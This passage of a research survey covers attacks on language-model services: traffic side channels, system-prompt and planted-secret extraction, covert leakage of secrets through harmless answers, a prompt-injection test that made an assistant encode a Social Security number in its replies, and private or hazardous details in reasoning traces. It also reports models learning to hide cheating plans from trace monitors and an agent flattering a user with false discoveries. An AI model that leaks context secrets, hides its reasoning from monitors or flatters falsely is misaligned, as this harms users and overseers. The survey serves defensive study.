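The danger is therefore greatest in specialized applications, where many users ask similar questions and an attacker can collect good examples in advance. An attacker targeting a general chatbot has to search far more possibilities.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, have since built a public collection of 60,000 conversations with ten open models. Using only the response traffic, their classifiers identified which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as programming or summarizing, in 67.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% by chance. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 bits of information, and the sizes of the bursts in which responses arrived supplied about 3.02 bits. The researchers ran the models on their own server and gave the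 classifier a complete list of possible answers, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

Network traffic can also reveal what a team of AI agents is doing, because each agent calls a model many times while it works. With about 85% accuracy, Pouryousef and colleagues identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing. When they removed all size information and kept only features such as timing, pauses and direction, accuracy was still between 54% and 59%, so disguising packet sizes would not be enough to hide the agents' activity.

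None of these four studies tried to read hidden reasoning, and hiding it probably makes eavesdropping harder. A service that streams the whole trace sends a long series of packets whose sizes depend on the words in the trace. If a service sends neither the trace nor a summary while the model is thinking, an eavesdropper sees mainly a pause, which shows roughly how long the model reasoned.

### Padding and batching

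Providers can disguise packet sizes by adding meaningless data (padding) or by sending several tokens together (batching). They can also insert fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or measured the effect on the area under the precision-recall curve, while Wei and colleagues measured how often the attacker identified the right question, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| Defense | Tested by | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
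|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | McDonald and Bar Or | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data |
| Batches of five tokens | McDonald and Bar Or | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less smooth display |
| Fake packets | McDonald and Bar Or | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | Wei and colleagues | 100% | 27% | Five to eight times the text data |
| Sending 20 steps together | Wei and colleagues | 100% | 52% | Longer gaps between pieces of text |
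| Padding to a fixed 1,024 bytes | Wei and colleagues | Up to 100% | 2% (chance) | 230 times the text data |

The first three rows cover models that were unusually resistant to the defenses. Sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models that McDonald and Bar Or tested. The scores with defenses in place also make the risk look greater than it is. Among models that scored around 90% with no added protection, the projected precision was 2.3% or lower when an eavesdropper tried to find a tenth of the target conversations. McDonald and Bar Or judged that random padding had probably reduced the practical risk to an acceptable level for the attacks known in 2025.

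Only fixed padding reduced the attack to chance, and it would enlarge real packets by less than the factor of 230 in the table. That factor compares the padding with the text alone, which averages four or five bytes a packet. Real packets also contain other data, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues found about 264 bytes of it for each group of tokens in one API. With that much other data, the same padding would make each packet about five times as large.

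The network company Cloudflare introduced random padding in 2024, after Weiss's study. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of their own findings in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. The changes at OpenAI and Microsoft added text of random length to streamed responses. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

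A provider's padding or batching does not always protect the user. When a company builds a medical chatbot on a commercial model, the provider sends the padded or batched response to the company's server, which often forwards it to the patient's browser one token at a time, without the padding. Someone on the patient's wireless network can then see the original pattern of word lengths. In October 2025, Zhang, Wu and colleagues surveyed seven common ways of deploying a model and found only one with full protection, in which a large AI company ran the chatbot itself and sent its text in large padded batches.

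They also simulated proper padding in the other six arrangements. In two, the attacker's accuracy at identifying one of ten topics fell to 10–11%, which is about chance. In the other four it stayed between 54% and 78%, because speculative decoding and similar techniques still revealed how many tokens arrived together. Those services would need to even out the grouping of tokens as well as their size. Companies that build on someone else's model often use standard web software that supports neither.

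## System prompts and secrets placed in the context

Developers often put private material in a model's context, such as their own instructions, a password or a customer's records, and tell the model not to reveal it. A user may be able to learn this material by questioning the model, without watching its traffic. In 2026 researchers got most of the models they tested to disclose a planted secret. They also found that some models reveal information about a secret while refusing to state it.

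### Why an instruction is weaker than an access control

A database with access controls checks who is asking before it releases a record. If a stranger fails the check, rewording the request won't help, because the record stays in the database.

No separate program decides whether the user may see a password in a system prompt. The model must read the password to withhold it, so the password can affect anything the model writes. Its secrecy depends on the model handling every request correctly, including requests the developer never thought of.

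The model also has to work out whose instructions take priority. Only labels in its context separate the developer's text from the user's. Eric Wallace and colleagues reported in 2024 that models often gave both the same priority, and that training could teach them to rank the developer's text higher. But *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) points out that this training makes a model tend to follow the ranking but does not enforce it.

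Secrecy instructions make disclosure less likely, but the size of the effect varies. On three open models, Qu and colleagues found that a protective system prompt cut near-verbatim extraction of reasoning from an average of 46% to 5%, or to 9.7% when the attack was adapted to it. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested protection for the system prompt itself on four commercial models and found a much smaller benefit. Simply telling the models not to reveal the prompt lowered the similarity between the extracted and real texts by 6%, and describing known attacks in detail lowered it by 18%.

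### How hidden text gets out

In direct disclosure, the model writes the hidden text in its answer. Successful requests often present the instructions as ordinary text that needs routine editing, and the model edits it without treating this as disclosure. Even a refusal can reveal a secret. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 trials of attempts to obtain a protected value from a model's context. The value reached the final answer in 52 trials, and in 27 of those the model quoted it while declining the request. A filter that searches answers for the exact value would catch these cases, but could miss a value that the model had rewritten.

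Outsiders can also infer a prompt from ordinary outputs, because the prompt shapes every answer. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe a 2025 study of PromptBase, a shop that sells prompts and shows one sample result for each. The study copied 46% of the prompts it sampled using only the result the seller had published, without having to break a secrecy instruction. Showing less output makes copying harder, but customers need to see what they are buying.

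A model's refusals can also reveal information about its secret. If a model will repeat any harmless text except text that contains part of the secret, a refusal confirms that part. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested this on three models by comparing requests that contained a three-character fragment of the secret with otherwise identical requests that did not. All three models always complied when the fragment was absent. When it was present, one model refused in 8 of 20 attempts, another refused in 10 of 20, and the third never refused. The researchers did not recover a whole secret this way. Green's experiment with the length of hidden reasoning relied on the same weakness.

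### The capture-the-flag study

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues wanted to know how common direct disclosure was across a large range of models. Earlier studies of this kind had covered two to ten models. In October 2026 they took the catalog of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, and removed duplicates and models that could not hold a conversation, which left 363 entries.

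Each model's system prompt contained a random code of 16 letters and digits and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, tried to extract the code. The researchers' software blanked out the code in the replies before the agent saw them, so the agent could not pass it from one conversation to another.

An attempt succeeded only if a reply contained the exact code, so no human or AI had to judge the replies. There are 62¹⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁸, possible codes, so a model could not have guessed the right one.

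The agent obtained the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. Another 17 were unreachable or unable to take part, and excluding them raises the share to 86%. The agent also obtained the code from four models released after the researchers had fixed their list, bringing the total to 300. Most of these successes took little effort, with ready-made techniques accounting for 234. The agent added 59 more while running unattended for about five and a half hours.

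Roughly 2,700 further conversations with the other 50 models produced only one capture. Most of the models that resisted came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, including these companies' newest general-purpose models in the catalog. The headline figure is therefore a poor guide to the strongest models. It counts each entry once, however many people use it, and the catalog contains many old, small and specialized models. But developers build products on such models, often because they are cheaper.

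A capture shows that a model followed a user's request over the developer's order at least once. The researchers mostly did not repeat attempts, so the study does not show how often each model would fail. It also cannot rank the techniques, because the researchers tried each one only on the models that earlier ones had failed to capture. A model's avoiding capture is weak evidence that it is secure, since another technique might have worked, and the strict criterion did not count partial or altered copies of the code.

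The code also had no stated purpose. The study did not test whether a model would leak a bank password or a medical record less often than a meaningless string.

### Harmless answers that carry information

All these captures required the model to write out the secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can leak a secret without stating it. They gave eight commercial models random numbers of one, two, four or eight digits to keep private. In a preliminary check, they asked for the secret directly 160 times, and the models refused every time.

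They then made harmless requests, such as for a list of random numbers. For each model, they trained a smaller model, called a decoder, on answers the original model wrote while protecting numbers that the researchers knew. Finally, they used the decoder to work out the secret from new answers.

They measured success in several ways. Exact match is the share of secrets that the decoder got completely right, and per-digit accuracy is the share of individual digits. A third measure, channel entropy, also takes account of the decoder's confidence:

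channel entropy = sum over all digits of the average of −log₂ q

Here q is the probability the decoder gave to the correct digit, so a lower score means more leakage. A decoder that has learned nothing gives each digit a probability of 0.1, so each position adds log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 bits and a two-digit secret scores 6.64 bits. If the decoder gives each correct digit a probability of 0.8, the score falls to 0.64 bits.

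For two-digit secrets, the decoder's exact-match rate was 100% on two models, and the lowest channel entropy was 0.54 bits. For four digits, the best exact-match rate was 82%, compared with 0.01% by chance. For eight digits, the best per-digit accuracy was 41%, compared with 10% by chance. Two of the eight models leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more.

The four-digit result is the most convincing because only 5 of the 98 four-digit numbers tested had appeared in the decoder's training data, whereas all the two-digit numbers had. But the published figures are best cases, because the researchers chose the most revealing request and the most successful decoder for each model. To reach 82%, they also had to adapt each request to the digits the decoder had already guessed. Requests for lists of numbers revealed far more than requests for stories or recipes, which revealed almost nothing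 about two-digit secrets.

### When secrecy makes a number conspicuous

Fairoze and colleagues think the main cause is that models avoid the number they are protecting. They call this suppression, and define it as

suppression = 1 − (how often the secret appears ÷ how often it would appear by chance)

Suppose the secret is 42 and a model writes many random two-digit numbers. By chance, about 1% of them would be 42. If only 0.3% are, suppression is 0.7. An observer who knows how often the model normally writes each number can notice that 42 is unusually rare.

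The best evidence for this explanation comes from contexts that contained several numbers, only one of which was secret. The decoder recovered the secret number from the leakier models far more often than chance, but did no better than chance on the other numbers. Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. That correlation mostly reflects the gap between models that leak and models that don't, and there was no clear pattern among the three leakiest.

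If suppression is the cause, a more forceful secrecy instruction could increase the leak, and on some models it did. The decoder identified 64% of one model's digits under a long formal policy, but only 5% under a one-line request for privacy. It had been trained on answers written under a third instruction, and the unfamiliar wording might partly explain the 5%. Unfamiliarity can't explain why the decoder did better under the formal policy than under the instruction it was trained on, where it identified 43%. Another model leaked about equally under every wording. Each of these figures is based on only ten secrets.

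Experiments by Qu and colleagues suggest that a more strongly worded instruction to keep a secret may reduce direct disclosure, but it may also make the secret easier to infer from harmless answers.

Besides missing numbers, the remaining text of an answer can reveal a secret. In another test, the researchers used 178 real user requests and one-digit secrets, and deleted every digit from the answers before a decoder saw them. The decoder still identified one model's secret 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the secrets in the training data, the decoders' accuracy fell to chance, so the decoders had been using a real link between the answers and the secrets.

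The evidence is weaker for ordinary personal information. The researchers gave a model randomly selected facts about an invented person, had it write routine texts such as emails, and trained a decoder to tell which facts had been in the context. The decoder detected 14% of the facts that were present, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. A language model looking for visible mentions detected 8%. The test used one model and one invented person.

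An attacker can do better by creating a signal on purpose. In one experiment, researchers used prompt injection to make a personal assistant encode the digits of a Social Security number in a harmless-looking feature of its replies. They recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials with one model and 29 of 70 with another, although neither model had disclosed it in almost 700 direct requests. The second model never wrote the number in plain text, but the first did in 69 trials, so a simple filter could have caught most of the first model's leak.

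To prevent leakage through harmless answers, a model would have to write the same kinds of answers whatever the secret was. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that if the secret is a short number, developers could train the model to produce every possible value equally often. They don't know how to do this for secrets in ordinary language, where nobody can list all the possibilities.

To carry out this attack, an attacker must know which model an application uses and how long the secret is, and must collect thousands of answers to train a decoder. Long passwords are much safer against this attack than four-digit PINs.

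### Prompts that never existed

An extracted system prompt is harder to verify than a secret that researchers planted themselves, because a model can easily produce a fake and the person extracting the prompt doesn't know the real text.

Green ran into this problem in May 2026, when he tried to use his side channel on the providers' system prompts. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, he writes that GPT and Claude models have no system prompt when a developer reaches them through the API. Their responses nevertheless indicated that they had one, and further questioning produced plausible but made-up text. The AI agent helping him congratulated him on each supposed discovery, but all of them were false.

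Green's claim that no such prompts exist may be too broad, since Anthropic was adding one in mid-2025 when developers switched on reasoning. Qu and colleagues also got OpenAI's o4-mini to produce text that matched a publicly reported system prompt for that model's API. The text included an unusual score that told the model how long its answers should be, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But a model might give different people the same invented text, a public report is not confirmation from OpenAI, and the match is a single observation.

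The same doubt applies to the largest claim in *Just Ask*, where Zheng and colleagues report extracting system prompts from all 41 commercial models they tested through OpenRouter in January 2026. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts and different techniques produced similar text. By their classification, only 2% of the results were verbatim, while 68% contained little beyond a basic identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest, which a model could write without having a system prompt.

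Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong company as their developer. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training on other companies' outputs. The error suggests that at least some of the extracted text came from the models' training, because a company is unlikely to name a competitor as the developer in its own prompt.

In tests with known prompts, agreement between attempts had a 0.94 correlation with accuracy. But all of those tests included a system prompt, so they do not show what happens when there is nothing to extract. The researchers also acknowledge that for most of the 41 models, their score measures agreement, not accuracy. Testing a model known to have no system prompt would show how often the method returns one anyway.

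Text similarity can be a misleading measure of whether an extracted prompt matches the real one. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarize upcoming events. A version that told the agent to refuse to do this scored 0.84 on ROUGE-L, because most of the words were the same. A version with the right meaning but a different format scored 0.27. The paper recommends also checking whether the extracted prompt makes a model behave like the original.

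The best confirmation of a leak is an exact copy of a long random code that the researcher planted. For a real product, researchers can instead compare the extracted text with the provider's own. Zheng and colleagues compared their result for one of xAI's Grok models with the prompt xAI had published, and measured a similarity of 0.89. They checked other results against open-source programs and prompts recovered from a coding tool's software package. Sometimes the owner confirms a leak, as Microsoft did in 2023 after a user made its Bing chatbot print its rules and internal codename.

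### Treating the prompt as public

Many security specialists think developers should stop relying on system prompts staying secret. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used software security guidance, includes system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP advises that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control, and that it should not contain passwords or similar data.

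OWASP says the real risk lies in what developers rely on the prompt to do. If a prompt says that only managers may view salaries, the developer is relying on the model to enforce that rule, which is a problem even if no one extracts the prompt. The application should check the user's identity and fetch salaries only for managers. An employee who extracted the prompt would then learn the rule but see no salaries. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also recommend enforcing important rules outside the model, with fixed checks on its outputs and actions.

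Many prompts are already effectively public. xAI publishes Grok's on the code-sharing site GitHub, where others have posted prompts extracted from more than 30 AI products. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of 14,904 customized versions of ChatGPT, in which 92% were judged vulnerable to prompt extraction.

A prompt can be worth keeping private even if it contains no passwords. Li and colleagues regard prompts as valuable intellectual property, because a competitor with a copy could reproduce much of a product at little cost. Zheng and colleagues warn that a prompt can reveal when a model makes exceptions to its safety rules, which helps people write jailbreaks. OWASP responds that attackers can work out many of these rules just by using the application. Reading a rule is still quicker than discovering it by experiment, so privacy may slow attackers down. How much privacy matters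 depends on what the prompt contains, but *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) notes that earlier research mostly examined whether outsiders could recover or override prompts, without studying their contents.

A developer can treat the instructions in a prompt as public, but not the private data an assistant needs. An assistant that arranges medical appointments has to see the user's calendar and perhaps some health records. The developer can limit what the assistant receives for each task and whom it can contact, but anything left in the context can still influence its output.

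## Private and hazardous material that appears only in the reasoning

A model that has to decide whether to reveal something often writes it in its reasoning first. Suppose an assistant with a user's profile in its context is booking a restaurant table, and the restaurant asks for the user's age. In its reasoning trace, the model may note that the user is 41, consider whether a restaurant needs to know that, and decide that it doesn't. The model then declines to give the age in its answer, but the trace now contains it.

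Safety training and filters do little to prevent this because both act mainly on the answer. As Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Safe Answers*, common training methods evaluate a response as a whole, so a safe answer can make up for unsafe reasoning. Most filter models were trained on prompts and finished answers, according to *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

Most of the measurements come from open models, whose traces researchers can read. But Panfilov and colleagues decoded encrypted reasoning blocks from commercial models and found that these models can also write out hazardous details before refusing a request.

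### Private data in the trace

Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) made the first detailed measurements in *Leaky Thoughts*. They invented 20 people with 26 facts each, such as name, age and health conditions, and eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. For each combination, they asked a model about one fact, which it should share only if the situation called for it. They also told the model to use placeholders instead of real values in its reasoning.

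The models rarely followed the instruction to use placeholders. DeepSeek-R1 used them in 5% of its traces, and the other seven reasoning models in about 1% or less. The share of traces containing at least one real value ranged from 19% to 78% across the eight models, and was between 49% and 55% for six of them.

The researchers read 100 leaky traces and 100 leaky answers to find out why the leaks happened. In about three quarters of the traces, the model had just recalled the one fact in question, which they compare to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. The leaks in answers had more varied causes. The most common, at 40%, was misjudging the situation, and only 9% came from reasoning that had spilled into the answer, so cleaning up the traces would not prevent most of the leaks in answers.

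When three models had to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers that kept private facts private rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning traces containing private facts rose by about 12. The models had become more cautious but no better at judging what to share, and two of the three also withheld more facts that they should have shared.

A private fact in a reasoning trace can do harm only if the trace leaks. On average, 5.6% of answers contained stray reasoning, and for one model 26.4% did. The researchers also tried to extract the traces and the system prompts. In about a quarter of cases, the extracted trace contained a private fact that the extracted system prompt did not. Those facts were all in the model's context already, so the trace only gave the attacker another way to reach them.

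### A safer answer and a leakier reply

Reasoning can make a model's answers safer while increasing the total private data the model writes. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (November 2026), Otroshi Shahreza measured both effects in four families of open models.

The models played assistants for Swiss organizations such as a hospital and a tax office. Each system prompt contained the records of three invented people and a rule that users could see only their own data. A logged-in user then asked for someone else's data, directly or indirectly, in one of six languages. There were 630 requests in all. A reply leaked if it contained an identifying detail from a protected record, such as a social security number, an address or a diagnosis. A leak that appeared in the trace but not in the answer counted as a hidden leak, so

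total exposure = leaks in answers + hidden leaks

With reasoning turned off, Qwen3 8B leaked protected data in 55% of its answers. With reasoning on, the figure fell to 42%, so anyone who checked only the answers would conclude that reasoning had improved privacy. But another 22% of replies had a hidden leak, which brought total exposure to 65%. (The parts don't quite add up because of rounding.)

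Whether reasoning helped overall depends on how well the trace stays hidden. In 1,000 requests, turning reasoning on would prevent about 130 leaks if nobody ever saw a trace, and add about 100 if outsiders saw every trace. The break-even point is

(55 − 42) ÷ (65 − 42) ≈ 57%

Reasoning therefore reduces the number of leaks that reach outsiders as long as fewer than about 57% of the leaks in hidden traces get out. A provider that hides traces reasonably well would expose fewer leaks with reasoning than without it, but an application that displays its traces would expose more.

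The results varied widely between models. The last column below, calculated from the others, gives the share of clean answers that came with a leaky trace.

| Model, with reasoning on | Leaks in answers | Hidden leaks | Total exposure | Clean answers with a leaky trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 65% | 38% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 50% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
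| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% | 89% | 52% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 50% | 49% |
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 87% | 33% |
| Apertus 70B | 51% | 20% | 73% | 41% |

Hidden leaks occurred in 3% to 49% of complete replies, but a low rate doesn't always mean that a model protects data well. Apertus 8B had few hidden leaks mainly because most of its answers leaked. Olmo 3.1 32B Think kept protected data out of almost all its answers, but half of its traces contained it.

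Gemma 4 31B's 3% rate suggests that a model can refuse these requests without writing out the record. It did worse on yes-or-no questions about someone's record, where 36% of its traces contained protected data that the one-word answer did not. For Apertus 8B, the figure was 87%.

Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce hidden leaks in any model tested, and in Olmo 3 7B Think they rose from 13% to 17%. When the user asked an unrelated question about the deadline for a form, that model repeated other people's records in 32% of its replies, compared with 7% or less for the other models.

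Private information that at first appeared only in the trace sometimes reached a later answer. One test used conversations in which a record appeared in the trace but not in the first answer. The test then removed the record from the system prompt, kept the trace in the conversation, and added a follow-up question from the user. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 such conversations, and Apertus 8B did so in 2 of 22. The other models almost never did.

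Refusals could reveal private information, as in the tests with planted secrets, because the model had read the record first. When a user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. The test included equal numbers of both groups, so a refusal meant a 75% chance that the person had a diagnosis.

Otroshi Shahreza used invented records and no protections outside the model, such as the access controls a real hospital should have. The percentages apply only to these requests and don't measure how often real assistants leak. The comparison between answers and traces is more reliable because both come from the same replies.

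### Removing private data from traces

One remedy is to scan the trace before anyone displays or stores it. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues tested this in March 2026 in *Safer Reasoning Traces*. They put 11 kinds of invented personal details into prompts for six models, two of them commercial, and counted how often a model repeated a detail anywhere in its output.

The average leakage rate was 52.3% with an ordinary prompt and 86.3% with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. The increase ranged from 7 to 47 percentage points, depending on the model. The reasoning steps were part of the visible output, so the results apply more to reasoning that users can see than to hidden traces. The step-by-step prompt also required a particular format, which may have caused some of the increase.

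With step-by-step reasoning, the models repeated names, employers and similar details 98.3% of the time, but repeated credit card and social security numbers, which are more sensitive, only 55.0% of the time. More reasoning increased leakage in some models and reduced it in others, so the steady rise that Green and colleagues saw in three models does not happen in every model.

The researchers compared four kinds of detector: fixed patterns, a simple statistical classifier, a model that recognizes names and similar items, and a language model acting as a judge. They weighted the scores by how sensitive the information was, so a card number counted nine times as much as a name. No detector was best across all models and lengths of reasoning, and they recommend combining several.

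Two of the methods have clear weaknesses. Pattern matching can detect a card number by its digits or an email address by its @ sign, but names and job titles have no such markers. The language model tended to give long replies and repeat its instructions, which risked creating a new leak, so the researchers had to restrict it to a short verdict in a fixed format.

A detector can keep private data out of a log, but only after the model has used the data. Green and colleagues intervened earlier, replacing the private values in each model's finished reasoning with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. On average across eight models, the privacy score of the answers rose by 3.1 percentage points, but the models' success at sharing what they should have shared fell by 8.1 points.

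That is a poor trade-off, although the results varied by model. One model gained 10 points of privacy and lost 3 points of usefulness. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B gained no privacy, because they used the values from the prompt instead of the placeholders in the trace. Cleaning a trace can't protect data that the model can still read elsewhere in its context.

### Hazardous details behind a refusal

Hazardous requests produce a similar mismatch. A model may work out how to do something dangerous in its reasoning, then refuse in its answer. In early 2025, *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues) scored the traces and answers of two DeepSeek models separately. The table gives the percentage of each that an automated judge rated safe.

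| Type of request | R1, answers | R1, traces | R1-70B, answers | R1-70B, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of laws and company policies | 51.6 | 48.5 | 46.0 | 40.4 |
| Cyberattacks | 7.4 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Misuse of code execution | 49.6 | 38.9 | 43.2 | 35.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 33.2 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 15.3 |

The traces were less safe than the answers in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 14 percentage points, with the widest gap for jailbreaks. But the answers were the bigger problem in these models, since in every test about half or more of them were unsafe.

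These gaps also understate how often a refusal follows unsafe reasoning, because replies with safe reasoning and an unsafe answer partly cancel out the opposite case in the averages. Yun and colleagues therefore counted each combination, using a small DeepSeek model and a standard set of harmful requests. Both parts were unsafe in 52.1% of replies, only the reasoning in 25.2%, only the answer in 1.3%, and neither in 21.4%. So more than half of the model's safe answers followed unsafe reasoning. On a second set of requests, 15.0% of replies combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer.

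Some of this reasoning is more dangerous than the rest. Zhou and colleagues describe traces in which the model works out directly useful details before refusing, and others in which it identifies the danger early and mentions only general information while looking for a safer way to help. A simple safe-or-unsafe score can miss this difference.

Automated judges are also less reliable on reasoning traces than on answers. Yun and colleagues had five people label 100 responses and compared their labels with those of six automated judges. All six did worse on traces, by 5 to 24 percentage points. The best, GPT-4o, judged 90% of the answers and 85% of the traces correctly. The 25.2% figure also came from GPT-4o, so it is approximate.

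Providers that want to filter reasoning face the same difficulty. In August 2026, Wu and colleagues measured the F1 scores of 18 filter models, which combine how much unsafe material a filter catches with how often its alarms are correct. Fourteen of the filters did best on prompts, less well on answers and worst on reasoning traces. The best filter for traces scored 86.1% on answers and 84.3% on traces, but another fell from 69.9% on answers to 59.6% on traces.

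The filters were much worse at locating the passage that made a text unsafe, and the best scored less than 15% for traces. A provider could use such a filter to block a whole trace, but not to cut out only the dangerous part.

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of reasoning traces and answers, covered 15 models with about 41,000 prompts each. Two language models scored every trace and answer for severity from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles. Traces scored higher on average than answers for all 15 models, but by at most 0.028 points. Most replies contained nothing serious, and three small open models accounted for the largest share of serious failures.

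Some of the 15 models were commercial ones from Anthropic and Google. Both companies normally returned summaries of the reasoning by then, so the "traces" from these models were probably summaries, which might leave out the worst details. The result for commercial models is therefore weaker evidence about the models' actual reasoning than the results for open models.

### What a trace reveals about censored topics

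A trace can also contain political information that a model's answer leaves out. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. They ran the prompts in February and March 2025 and compared each trace with its answer:

relevance score = topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the trace × 100

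The score was zero for 72 topics (about 11%), where the trace used words from the topic but the answer used none. These zero scores were most common for topics about the legal system, politics and history. Another 12 topics produced only an error message or a blank reply.

None of the 20 harmless comparison topics scored zero, but that alone is weak evidence. If the true rate of zero scores for harmless topics were also 11%, the chance of finding none among 20 would be about one in ten. The full range of scores is stronger evidence, because sensitive topics scored significantly lower than harmless ones.

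The researchers also gave R1's traces to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answers with R1's. R1's answers were less likely to include words such as "transparency", "objective" and "government". Some of this could be due to differences in style between the models, but it fits the pattern of political omissions.

Reading the trace doesn't always reveal what the answer omits. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that R1-70B's reasoning was often empty when it refused a question. The model also skipped its reasoning before some short, harmless answers, so an empty trace doesn't prove censorship.

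In other cases, the reasoning also repeats the official position. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1 repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan in its traces and failed all ten of the study's questions in both Chinese and English. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models sometimes gave correct answers on subjects they usually misrepresented, and that turning reasoning on did not significantly change their honesty. A trace that omits facts is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't know them.

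### Why not train the reasoning to be clean?

The obvious response is to train the trace as well as the answer. Yun and colleagues did this in September 2026 with three open models. They generated five responses to each harmful request and had a language model score the reasoning and the answer separately, from 1 (least safe) to 5. Part of the training used a combined score:

combined score = the lower of the two scores

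A response with a perfect answer but reasoning rated 2 therefore gets a combined score of 2. The method weights responses by score, and each extra point makes a response count about 55 times as much in the target the model learns to match. Separate training on harmless requests keeps the model close to its original behavior, so that it doesn't start refusing everything. The researchers report that both traces and answers became safer, with limited damage to the models' general abilities.

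Li, Hou and colleagues changed the reasoning without retraining the model. For each of their 20 principles, they averaged the model's internal activity on safe text and on unsafe text. As the model wrote, their system nudged its activity toward the safe average whenever it came closer to the unsafe one. In the best cases, this cut unsafe traces by 77% and unsafe answers by 48%. One model kept 97.7% of its accuracy on general tests. The smallest model improved much less, with 11% to 18% fewer unsafe outputs overall.

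Providers have a reason to hesitate even if such methods work. Suppose a model gets credit for a good answer and a penalty for anything bad that a judge finds in its trace:

training score = quality of the answer − penalty for the trace

If training penalizes a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the plan, carrying it out without writing it down, or describing it in words the judge doesn't recognize. Hiding the plan earns a higher training score than giving it up if cheating produces a better-looking answer. OpenAI researchers have seen models learn to hide plans this way, and the company chose not to train o1's reasoning traces to follow its policies.

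Unsafe reasoning is easier to disguise from a judge that makes mistakes. Yun and colleagues trained with scores from GPT-4o-mini and checked the results with GPT-4o, a related model that had been wrong about 15% of traces in their own test. If training taught a model to phrase unsafe reasoning in a way that both judges miss, the result would look like an improvement. The answers also became safer, which suggests that the change wasn't only cosmetic but doesn't rule out some disguise.

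The danger probably depends on what the training removes. If a trace refers to "the user's age" instead of 41, a monitor can still follow how the model decided to withhold the age. Training a model to use such placeholders would therefore hide little that a monitor needs. It might make the model less useful, though, as replacing the values did in the experiments by Green and colleagues.

Hazardous details are harder to remove safely from the reasoning, because the sentence that contains one may also be the best sign that the model is considering helping an attacker. A provider that leaves such sentences in the trace for its monitors has to keep it away from everyone else.

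## How providers now protect hidden reasoning, and what it costs

A provider can protect a model's reasoning from outsiders by limiting where an encrypted reasoning block works, keeping the reasoning on its own servers, deleting it, or training the model not to repeat it. All of these measures have drawbacks, often for developers who never tried to extract anything.

### Checking the conversation

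The reasoning blocks that researchers replayed in mid-2026 worked in any conversation. Anthropic has since introduced a form of context binding that it calls preserved thinking. When a customer's software sends a reasoning block back, the API checks that the system prompt, tool list and all earlier messages are the same as when Claude wrote the block, and returns an error if anything has changed.

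Anthropic says that people could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before an encrypted reasoning block, and that distillation campaigns commonly did this. The check on preceding messages also stops someone from moving a block into an unrelated conversation, because different messages would come before it.

At first the check applied only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, on Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation abuse there. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every account, including those that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. People who use Anthropic's own applications, such as Claude Code, don't have to change anything.

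In August, Panfilov and colleagues could no longer reproduce their main extraction results, so other changes had probably stopped their attack before this check took effect.

### An honest developer meets the check

A company might run a programming agent on Claude in a conversation that reaches 180,000 tokens after 40 turns, and every new request has to include all of them. To save money, the company's software could replace the first 30 turns with a 2,000-token summary and keep the last ten word for word, with their reasoning blocks. Those ten turns and their reasoning total 30,000 tokens, so the next request would be 32,000 tokens long.

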